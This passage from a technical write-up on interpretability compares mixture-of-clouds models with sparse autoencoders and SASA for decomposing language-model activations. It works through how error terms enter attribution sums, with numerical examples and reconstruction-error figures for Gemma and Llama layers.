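The mixtures usually had higher reconstruction error than sparse autoencoders. At layer 6 of Gemma, the error was 0.80 for the mixture with 32,000 clouds and 0.59 for the sparse autoencoder. The paper says that this holds in all settings, but its own figures show lower error for the mixtures at layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023) and, with 32,000 clouds, slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma. Using only the nearest k-means centre gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as high as the mixture's, so the local directions capture a useful but limited part of the variation.

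Concepts can still split between clouds. Of 670 clouds that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. More basically, a mixture assigns a vector to a region, while SASA writes it as a sum of several concepts. If a token is about both a weekday and a sport, SASA can use one group for each, but the mixture needs a cloud that covers the combination or a local direction that captures one of them.

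### The error term and the sum

Neither method rebuilds φ exactly, so a complete attribution has to include an error term e. For SASA with a linear head,

logit = Σ w·(D_kE_kφ) + w·e + b,

where the sum runs over the active groups. Take φ = (3, 2, 1, 1) and w = (2, 1, 1, −1) again, with a score of 8 before the bias. If two groups return (2.8, 1.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9, 0), they contribute 7.5 and 0.9. The error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 1), which contributes −0.4 and restores the total of 8. (SASA first normalises each vector, so its parts have to be scaled back, and the mean it subtracts needs a term of its own.)

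Unlike MCD's remainder, which is orthogonal to every concept, the error term e can lie partly inside a group's own subspace. Even in the ideal case of Dalili and Mahdavi's proof, the nuclear-norm penalty makes the best group return only a fraction 1 − λd/(2t²) of the feature. With d = 2, t = 5 and λ = 1, this is 96%, so the group's contribution is 4% too small for every class. MCD's completeness score η therefore can't bound the gap here, although the general bound based on the length of e still applies.

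Overlap between groups can also contribute to the error. *Structuring Sparsity* introduced the block-sparse featurizer, a close relative of SASA for image models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version in which each active group returns the orthogonal projection of φ onto its subspace. In the earlier example with concepts along (1, 0) and (1, 1), such projections contributed 3 and 5 to a score of 5, so the error term would have to contribute −3 to make the sum correct. This equals the first concept's contribution in magnitude. Training discourages such errors because it minimises e, at least for groups that are often active together. SASA's encoder is separate from its decoder, so it can learn to avoid some of this double counting.

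For a mixture dominated by one cloud, the corresponding sum is

logit = w·μ_k + w·(W_kz) + w·e + b.

The term w·μ_k is the same for every input in the region, like the constant that centring adds to PCA, so the local directions explain only how an input differs from others in its region. They also understate that difference, because the method treats part of it as noise. With one local direction of length 2 and a noise variance of 1, an offset of 5 along that direction becomes 4, and the remaining 1 goes into the error.

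These exact sums need a linear head, but both papers worked at layers followed by many non-linear layers. Adding e back still reproduces the model's output exactly, but no fixed list w divides that output among the parts. Shapley values that include the error term as an additional participant would add up to the change from the baseline. With 20 active groups and an error term, computing them exactly would take 2²¹ (about two million) runs of the remaining layers for each prediction.
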